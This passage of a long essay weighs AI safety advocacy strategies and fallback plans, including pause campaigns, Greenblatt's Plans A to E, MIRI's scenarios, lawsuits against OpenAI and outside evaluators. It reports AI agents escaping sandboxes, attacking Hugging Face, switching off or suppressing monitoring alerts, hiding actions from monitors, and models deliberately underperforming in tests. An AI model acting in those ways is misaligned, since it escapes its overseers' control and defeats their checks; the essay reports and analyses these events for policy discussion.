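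SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois passed, so companies and governors do not block every safety bill, however mild. The campaigners could more easily defend the narrower claim that the industry can block the parts of a bill that burden it, since SB 53 passed after the audit and shutdown requirements were removed.

Calvin's reading implies that the laws should grow stricter as advocates keep trying. Illinois has restored compulsory audits, and Trahan's rewrite would extend them to AI that builds its own successors. No state has restored the off switch or begun to limit training. The first compulsory audits will take place at least three years and three months after Newsom's veto. This progress is a reasonable start for an advocate who expects superintelligence around 2040, but one who expects it by 2028 would have to count even the audits as a success that came too late.

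## Planning for failure, and whether it weakens the demand

An advocate who expects superintelligence by 2028 has to ask what could still go well if governments have done very little by then. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges the possibilities by how much political will there is for safety. Despite the title, it describes five plans, and each gives safety researchers less to work with than the one before. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control.

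| Plan | Who acts | What they have for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems that may not be quite ready |
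| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power | Reduce some risks and prepare AI systems that might be safe to hand over to |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Try to create more political will |

Handing over here means letting AI systems take over safety research, and eventually much else, once people have some reason to trust them.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI taking control from humans at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The blogger Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second out of 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That is a good record on questions that are soon settled, but nobody can score a forecast of AI takeover in the same way.

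Plan A is by far the safest, but Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D after weighing how likely each plan is and how much risk it leaves. On that view, the staff and leaders of AI companies matter more than legislators. For Plan E, the last fallback on his list, he advised building political will, which means more campaigning.

### Safety work inside the companies

Plan C requires a company that is ahead of its competitors and whose leaders are willing to use the extra time to work on safety. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm might do this once the risk was high enough, but two companies that are level have no extra time to use.

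Under Plan D the leaders are unwilling, and a small team has to work within what the company allows. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, described an extreme case in which a company occasionally talks about the dangers of AI but only ten employees are really worried about misalignment. Anything they do has to be cheap, use little computing power and hardly inconvenience anyone else, or managers will undo it. Within those limits they could gather evidence of danger, add some safeguards and do alignment research. Outsiders could help by developing inexpensive safety methods in advance, in a form the ten could bring into the company. Shlegeris thought such a group might reduce the risk substantially. He also thought that if AI advances quickly, there may well be no more political will than this.

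Unlike an Off Switch or a state law, this fallback can work even if governments do nothing, but it depends on the company. Ten employees cannot stop a training run, and the company can disband their team, as OpenAI did with the team it set up to automate alignment research. OpenAI still employed safety staff when its systems attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so employing such people does not guarantee that a company can contain what it builds. Nobody has measured how much risk a small team removes. Shlegeris's "substantially" is his own judgement, and someone who thinks alignment is as hard as MIRI does would expect the reduction to be close to zero.

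### Plans that survive a mistaken assumption

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* for people who kept asking what the plan was. He thought "plan" was the wrong word. Someone starting a company needs a plan, he reasoned, because the company certainly won't exist unless someone creates it. But he believed humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it gained no more influence, so a list of measures that each improved the odds was enough for now. His list had alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security (such as protecting AI models from theft), and AI companies that succeed while staying careful. He acknowledged that many of his readers thought the careful companies did more harm than good.

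Other advocates reach a similar view by counting assumptions. One critic found eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan relied on, and said there were many more. If eight conditions each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being met, a plan that needed all of them would have a 43 per cent chance of working. The critic called such plans depth-first and wanted breadth-first plans, which have several routes to success and need only one to work. Three independent routes with a 40 per cent chance each would give a 78 per cent chance that at least one works, although each alone is less likely to work than Google's plan on these invented numbers. Google's plan has a little breadth, because the company means to train its models not to pursue bad goals and also to limit the damage if that training fails.

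The 78 per cent figure is too high, since real routes tend to share assumptions. Alignment research, careful companies and the ten employees all depend on researchers being able to tell whether an AI system is safe. If they can't, all three fail. A movement that splits its people among three routes may also do each of them badly. A new route is most valuable when it would still work if the assumption behind the others were wrong.

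#### Four ways governments might respond

The same critic considered *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* the broadest plan anyone had published. In it, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI asked how the world would cope with loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule in each of four futures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the reasoning more plainly.

In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to restrict AI and then probably use them. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence first. It would have to protect its secrets and know how far ahead it was, and its lead is hard to measure when a model may deliberately underperform in tests. Barnett and Scher think even a clear American victory would not last, because power would pass to the systems America had built.

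Light-Touch is roughly the situation of April 2026, when governments left most decisions to the companies. MIRI thinks it may carry slightly less risk of war or authoritarian rule than a national project. But it would give many people, including terrorists, access to very capable models, and would do nothing to prevent loss of control. In Threat of Sabotage, countries deter each other from dangerous projects by threatening cyberattacks or the destruction of data centres. They would have to detect such a project before it was finished, and a threat could lead to war. A country that had given up on military advantage might also still build a dangerous system to make money.

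Barnett and Scher judged that every future except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk. Their work includes research questions for all four futures, which would help someone stuck in one of the other three, but it recommends only Off Switch and Halt. Greenblatt's Plans C and D take place in a future much like Light-Touch. He would put most of the effort into making that future less deadly, while MIRI would put it into getting out.

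#### The AI Futures Project's plan

The most detailed recommendation is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China agree to slow down. The group calls this Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, called it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

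Plan A includes a fallback in case it collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview with Kokotajlo, lists among the plan's principles that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down, each country could use kill switches to destroy the computing power its rival had added since signing, so neither could leave with many more chips than it had at the start.

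That protects against a treaty that fails after governments sign it. The group also sketches four alternatives in case they never sign, whose letters only roughly match Greenblatt's. The United States could sabotage its rivals' projects to gain time (Plan B), use up its lead on safety work (Plan C) or simply race (Plan D). In Plan S, countries shut down AI development altogether. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors said he had gone into less detail on these alternatives and left their endings ambiguous, so the parts that deal with political failure are the least developed.

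Even sympathetic readers had doubts about this. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that the problem is simply hard and that this is the best plan available. Tyler John agreed but still wanted "more nimble plans". Greenblatt had already addressed this sort of worry in his endorsement, where he said the plan was fairly robust to being carried out partially or badly because verification and openness about research would provide much of the benefit. Another reader pointed out that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, which he thought was the simplest promise for a candidate to make. MIRI's US National Project comes close to that case, so together the two groups' plans cover more than either does alone.

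Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thought the attempt might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S. The AI Futures Project worries that a complete shutdown would be hard to get support for and would break down over time, though one of its authors conceded that Plan S might be the better plan. Each side can therefore treat the other's preferred plan as its fallback.

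### What a fallback is worth

Some arithmetic helps to compare campaigning with preparing for failure. Let p be the chance that governments adopt the policy in time. Let s be humanity's chance of survival if they do, and f its chance if they don't. The overall chance of survival is then

S = ps + (1 − p)f.

If the policy has a 0.1 chance of succeeding (p), and the chance of survival is 0.93 if it succeeds (s) and 0.55 if it fails (f), then the overall chance of survival (S) is about 0.59. Most of that comes from worlds in which the policy fails. The value of s is based on Greenblatt's 7 per cent takeover risk for Plan A and treats avoiding takeover as survival, while p and f are invented.

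Now suppose a donor can pay for a campaign that raises p by a, or for safety work that raises f by b. The campaign adds a(s − f) to the chance of survival. The safety work adds (1 − p)b, because it helps only if the policy fails. Safety work is the better choice when

(1 − p)b > a(s − f).

If the campaign would raise p by one percentage point, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.38, or 0.0038. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.0042, so the safety work is the better choice if it raises f by more than 0.42 of a percentage point. A small improvement in the fallback can match a larger improvement in the odds of a treaty because the fallback is needed nine times out of ten, and a treaty makes a difference of only 38 percentage points if it happens.

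The formula doesn't show which of the two improvements is cheaper for a donor. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy, partly because so few people do it, as Green-Lowe also complained. It reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". That is good evidence that hardly anyone has made the takeover argument to these officials, but weaker evidence that a treaty would follow if more people did.

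The formula also undervalues campaigning because it allows only two outcomes. A failed campaign for a treaty might still win something useful, such as stronger national laws. Suppose the same campaign also moves two percentage points of probability from complete failure to a middling outcome in which the chance of survival is 0.7. That adds another 0.003, nearly as much as the treaty, and the safety work would then have to raise f by about 0.76 percentage points to match the campaign. PauseAI US relies on gains of this kind in its appeal to donors.

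Some pessimists reason the opposite way. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* put the chance of losing control at 98 per cent if the large companies continue roughly as they are. The commenter concluded that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely strokes of luck, above all a sudden surge of political will. If hardly anything can raise f, it makes sense to plan for success, however improbable it is.

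### Whether a fallback weakens the demand

All of this assumes that work on a fallback does not change p. Da Rui and Fournes give reasons to doubt that. They say the belief that "a pause is impossible" is self-fulfilling, because it is a major reason so few people try to stop the race. They also argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. If they are right, talking too much about what to do after losing makes a movement more likely to lose.

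Suppose preparing the fallback lowers p by c. Safety work then beats the campaign only when

(1 − p + c)b > (a + c)(s − f).

The table shows how many percentage points the work has to add to f if the alternative is still a campaign that would raise p by one point. In every row, s is 0.93.

| Belief | No effect on p | Costs one point of p | Destroys all of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy unlikely, fair chance without it (p = 0.1, f = 0.55) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
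| Policy as likely as not, fair chance without it (p = 0.5, f = 0.55) | 0.76 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Policy unlikely, little chance without it (p = 0.1, f = 0.05) | 0.98 | 1.9 | 9.7 |

In the first row, a cost of one point doubles what the fallback has to achieve, so the objection is serious. But the cost can never exceed p. Someone who gives a treaty one chance in ten, and who thinks safety work could raise f from 55 to 60 per cent, should do the work even if it eliminated any chance of a treaty. The objection is much stronger for someone optimistic about policy. It is also strong for someone with MIRI's outlook, who would need the fallback to nearly triple a 5 per cent chance of survival to justify losing the chance of a treaty.

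How large c is depends on whose beliefs matter. In a trust dilemma, believing that the race is unstoppable helps keep it going, and Da Rui and Fournes make this point about American claims that China will never stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, confidence that the other side would stop is not enough to make either side stop. A government may also hesitate for reasons other than fatalism. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

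In either case, what governments believe about each other matters most. Campaigners' private expectations matter only if they affect how hard people work or what they ask for. PauseAI's fear about effort looks exaggerated. An Australian who campaigns alongside its volunteers at first gave a pause treaty about a 15 per cent chance, and after the events of 2026 still put it well below 50 per cent. MIRI campaigns for a halt although it expects to fail. Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Project's Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for. These people are unusually committed, and a larger movement might lose heart more easily.

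There is better evidence that expecting to lose changes what people ask for. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recounts conversations about a pause with people in AI safety. They usually responded that a pause wasn't politically feasible and that advocates should be content with nudges in the right direction. Those people had replaced the demand for a pause with a smaller demand, so they had no fallback for the failure of a pause. A movement can prepare for refusal without lowering its demand, but in practice it is easy to confuse the two.

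Opponents could also use the fallback against the demand. In the riverside street example, a councillor might cite the residents' evacuation plan as a reason to postpone the flood wall. The residents can answer that a van would save them but not their houses. AI companies can similarly point to their safety teams when a legislator proposes a binding rule. Advocates can reply that Greenblatt, who recommends working with such teams, still considers a world where they are the main protection far more dangerous than one with a treaty. Nobody seems to have tested how a published fallback affects legislators' votes, so it is unknown whether they would accept that reply.

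Work on a fallback can also raise p. As PauseAI's Australian director said, volunteers rely on technical research when they meet politicians, and a team inside a company might produce the evidence that alarms a minister. In that case, c would be negative in the formula. If safety work raised p by as much as the campaign would, it would be the better choice however little it raised f.

#### One demand and several acceptable results

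PauseAI is open to policies other than a pause. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe, and say they would support a better one if it appeared. In the comments, PauseAI said the voters it organises could also back red lines, an international AI agency or systems for verifying what companies do. The group asks for a pause partly because it thinks that is the safest policy, and partly because politicians and companies find it harder to twist a precise request. It also has a fallback plan for its own funding. When a volunteer asked what would happen after October 2026, PauseAI said a new donation should pay for about two more months, and that it would return to being run by volunteers if the money ran out.

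PauseAI has one public demand, several results it would accept and a contingency plan for its own survival. This addresses most of the worry about portfolios, because supporters only have to remember the demand. It has no plan for a world in which no government acts, and its leaders would say that making one is someone else's job.

Zvi combines the two attitudes in his reply to people who say America or China would never agree to Plan A: "Not with that attitude. If true, get cracking on figuring out an alternative." His call for an alternative keeps the reply from being wishful thinking. An advocate can refuse to tell politicians that a pause is impossible and still spend some evenings preparing for the likelihood that it won't come in time.

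### The ability to pause as a fallback

Some advocates try to avoid the choice by treating the ability to pause AI development as the fallback for every other plan. Someone who trusts careful companies or automated alignment research could be wrong, and would then want somebody to be able to stop development. On this view, it is reckless to rely on one technical route with no means of stopping, whatever one thinks of a pause today. Da Rui and Fournes point out that even Anthropic has publicly favoured giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, regarded the capacity to pause as the minimum and thought advocates could present it to policymakers in more palatable ways.

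MIRI also proposes a plan for when a halt is not yet politically feasible. Governments could start building its Off Switch without agreeing that they will ever need it. They might want it anyway, since monitoring AI development would help against terrorism too. MIRI expects construction to take years, so it wants work to begin before anyone is ready to use the switch. A recognised AI disaster might then lead to a short pause, either worldwide or in the United States alone if other countries were not close to building dangerous systems. The United States could use its own pause as leverage for a global one, and governments could use the time to set up a lasting moratorium.

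This is a good fallback for a campaign that wins part of what it asks for. If governments refuse to build the switch, the fallback has no effect on f, and advocates can turn only to the companies. The switch may also get harder to build. MIRI notes that monitoring chips is promising because so few suppliers make them, and that this advantage would shrink if the supply chain expanded before monitoring began. Governments that have a switch also need a reason to use it in time, and MIRI warns that a catastrophe might come without a smaller disaster first to alert them.

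### Different plans for different groups

A single organisation may struggle to demand a pause while also helping an AI company with its safety work, but this is less difficult for a movement made up of many organisations. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes one camp that works on an international slowdown and another that works on making AI safe without one. People in the first camp tend to think that AI will go badly under present conditions, while people in the second tend to think a modest safety effort is enough, or at least easier than a treaty. Each camp is glad that the other exists as a backup, without expecting much from it, and the two plans "are not opposed to each other".

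Dividing the work also makes the formula's choice between a and b easier, because most people cannot do both kinds of work. A software developer who left his job to volunteer for PauseAI said in the comments that he could not have worked in AI safety research but was able to organise and do outreach. If he stopped campaigning, f would not go up. Donors, however, can quickly move money from one camp to the other, so they do have to compare the two. Their choice depends mostly on how hard they think alignment is.

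What one organisation says can affect the reputation of others. Some advocates worry that opponents will answer every modest transparency bill by pointing out that its supporters really want to stop AI. Others reply that an advocate loses little by calling a pause the best solution while admitting that it isn't yet politically possible, and that asking only for transparency leaves legislators unaware that anyone wants more. The second group has a point about candour, because a hidden preference for a pause would not stay hidden for long. As Leicht warned, a politician's assistant can find out in minutes what an organisation has said before. But PauseAI thinks a phrase similar to "not yet possible" keeps people from trying, and a moderate group that repeats it in every meeting makes PauseAI's work harder. The moderate group could instead say that it is asking for transparency now and would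 also support a pause.

There is some agreement that the plans should run side by side. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends pursuing what is possible today while preparing policies for when politicians are more concerned. The danger is that each group will assume another is covering the remaining possibilities, as Scott Alexander's policy specialists did in 2022. Several people have since written plans down, but Plans B, C, D and S in *AI 2040* are still short sketches, of little help to someone who has to act on them within a few months.

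## Pressure on companies when no law binds them

Advocates whose bills fail can try to influence AI companies in other ways. Campaigners can embarrass a company, suppliers can refuse to sell to it, officials and private citizens can sue it under existing laws, and employees can refuse to work. Companies can also choose to slow down. By December 2026 people had tried most of these methods, but none had stopped frontier training for more than a few weeks.

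### Holding companies to their word

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to test their models for severe risks and be open about the results. In 2025 PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking them. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first letting the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine it. PauseAI's supporters protested outside DeepMind's London office in June. In August the group published an open letter to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed by more than 60 British politicians.

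A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence of that, because TIME magazine had also publicised the omission and Google may have planned to share the new model anyway. PauseAI had asked for little, since the institute can test a model but cannot block its release. The campaign also cost little, as PauseAI's whole British operation runs on about £100,000 a year. Several of the MPs who signed the letter later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI had proposed. Because PauseAI wants legislation, those speeches may have helped it more than Google's concession did.

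The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, does this kind of work full time. It has tracked which companies keep their Seoul promises, and in 2025 it helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents about how OpenAI's leaders run the company. OpenAI subpoenaed records from both the group and Nathan Calvin.

Watchdogs matter because companies can quietly withdraw voluntary promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. It promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy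 was outdated and that its current one did set thresholds for the fourth level. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people were likely to open. Journalists who read such documents can embarrass a company that breaks a promise, but a company can also avoid this by promising less.

### Asking suppliers to stop

PauseAI's second route to a pause is through the chip suppliers Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The circuits on these chips are so fine that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells the machines for this. TSMC has the factories and experience to make good chips in large numbers. A competitor would need years to replace either company.

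AI development would not stop immediately if a supplier such as ASML or TSMC refused to sell. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so companies could continue training models of about the current size. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it owns until they needed parts or repairs. A refusal by TSMC would have the fastest effect because deliveries of new chips would stop, but companies could still get more out of their existing chips with better algorithms.

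None of the three has much reason to agree. A supplier that stopped alone would lose some of its best customers, and those customers could sue it for breaking contracts. Shareholders could replace the managers responsible. An AI company that slows down can at least spend the time making its own models safer, whereas a chipmaker would only have idle factories. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, even disagreed with the voluntary slowdown that several AI companies supported in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

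PauseAI would also lobby governments that have power over the suppliers. The Dutch government has set a precedent by never letting ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. But it did so under American pressure, and the restriction disadvantaged a rival of the United States, whereas a pause would require it to withhold the machines from companies that supply American developers. This lobbying would achieve almost nothing if no government acted.

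### Suing under existing laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety. The theory suits AI risk because a judge can order a dangerous activity to stop before it does its worst harm. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported his claim that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of agents escaping their test environment while assuring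 the public that it tested under strict controls. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. California cities and counties used it to sue makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, nineteen years after the case began. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers in 2021. If Bonta's case takes nearly as long as the paint case, it will come too late to help an advocate who expects superintelligence by 2028, unless the judge issues an early order.

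The size of the fines is also uncertain. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, put the penalty at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every user misled by a false assurance.

Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Advocates who want both lawsuits and openness therefore have an awkward choice, although the state laws on incident reporting limit how much a company can hide.

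At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed his case. They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. Private plaintiffs have brought similar claims, arguing that chatbots are defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and the company later settled. Such cases make careless releases more expensive, but a company can respond by improving its chatbot's behavior without slowing work on the next model. Damages are also a weak deterrent against human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them.

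Charity law also gave two states leverage over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Opponents of its plan to restructure as a more conventional company asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. In October 2025 the two officials let the restructuring proceed on conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a model's release. This power required no new law, but it applies to releases, and the systems that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing.

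In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that officials should use the laws they have instead of panicking. Bonta's case will test that advice. If he wins, a court could impose safety duties on OpenAI that Congress has not, and other companies would probably change their practices to avoid being sued too.

### What employees can refuse

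Employees can put pressure on an AI company faster than a court can. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days, but nobody has organised a comparable threat over safety.

Tech workers have sometimes persuaded their employers to change policy. In 2018, staff protests led Google to give up a contract to analyse military drone footage, and the company then promised not to design AI for weapons. Like Anthropic's safety levels, this promise was one the company could reverse itself, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

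In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for government action. Their choice fits the race argument, since they could have made demands of their employers instead. The signatories lent their authority to the policy-first strategy, so the letter is little help as a fallback if governments ignore it.

Individual employees have attracted more attention by speaking out. In September Jacob Coxon, who had left his research job at Anthropic, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who had stayed, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown days later. The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents had already put the companies under pressure, so Coxon's statement was at most one of several causes.

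da Rui and Fournes count such departures as an important signal to the public and the experts. They also have a cost. If a company has only ten people who worry seriously about misalignment, as in Shlegeris's example, each resignation leaves nine to run the tests and argue with managers.

### When companies slow themselves down

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the most prominent appeal for restraint by the head of an AI company. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic would begin by admitting evaluators, whether or not other companies did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call for a slowdown, while Huang and President Trump disagreed.

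Seven months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction by removing its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is clear evidence that competition undoes voluntary restraint, since the company wrote the reason into its own policy. A pledge with that exception is weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

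Yet AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models heading towards release. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks the same summer.

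In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after testing its repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the test, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

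These pauses show that companies can exercise some restraint despite competition, but they were short. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, far less than the six months by which MIRI's researchers thought the nearest Chinese company trailed the United States. The pauses were also meant to repair the containment of existing models, so they could end once a list of software faults was fixed. A pause to let alignment research catch up would have no such obvious end, and a company could not limit its losses in the same way.

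OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, in an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not checked the repairs when they published their findings three weeks after training restarted.

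#### Faster progress during the calls to slow down

Anthropic's own research was speeding up when Amodei published his essay. After an 11-week investigation, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was contributing heavily to the company's progress. Its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, the last in September or October.

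ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. Amodei's essay called for everyone to slow down, but he had not promised that Anthropic would do so alone, so the company broke no pledge by not going first. A few weeks is too short a time to judge whether the essay changed anything.

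Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

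METR's estimate of 1.9 falls just below two, but the comparison is not exact. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work slightly before October 2025, progress was further above the rate without AI than 1.9 suggests. METR raised a similar doubt about another of the company's limits. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that sets a limit and also judges how close it is to that limit can easily decide unclear cases in its own favor.

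Wimbish and Dayen offer a less flattering explanation for the companies' enthusiasm. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money very quickly, and an industry-wide slowdown would let them spend less without giving a competitor an advantage. If finances are the real motive, restraint will last only as long as money is short. METR's findings don't settle whether they are, because a company could speed up its research with AI and still want to spend less on computers.

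The same paper calls coordination between the largest companies a cartel. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce normally risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop them from raising prices together. Amodei wanted the companies to have permission to coordinate, so his second step also depends on government.

### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's promise to admit evaluators came closest to becoming a practice. Altman matched it the same day, offering outsiders what he called "employee-like access". The table compares what the two companies had arranged by late November.

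| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which employees it may interview |
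| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without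 revealing what it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication.

Redactions can still remove most of the evidence an outsider needs. In the separate study of research speed, which Anthropic had arranged before Amodei's essay, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help competitors go faster. His concern is reasonable, since an advocate who fears a race would not want to publish details that could speed it up. But the public then has to trust METR, which the company chose and which can see only what the company agrees to show.

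OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Investigators often learn what to look for when an employee mentions a problem in passing. OpenAI answered that the evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

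Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says a team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had picked credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but thought it was walking back Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a weaker voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention what Altman had said earlier that month. Mowshowitz hoped that the first phase would lead to something better. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*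 (2026) was harsher, arguing that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

Time is another constraint. The three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people have four months, which is better, but they still have to keep up with a company whose models change constantly.

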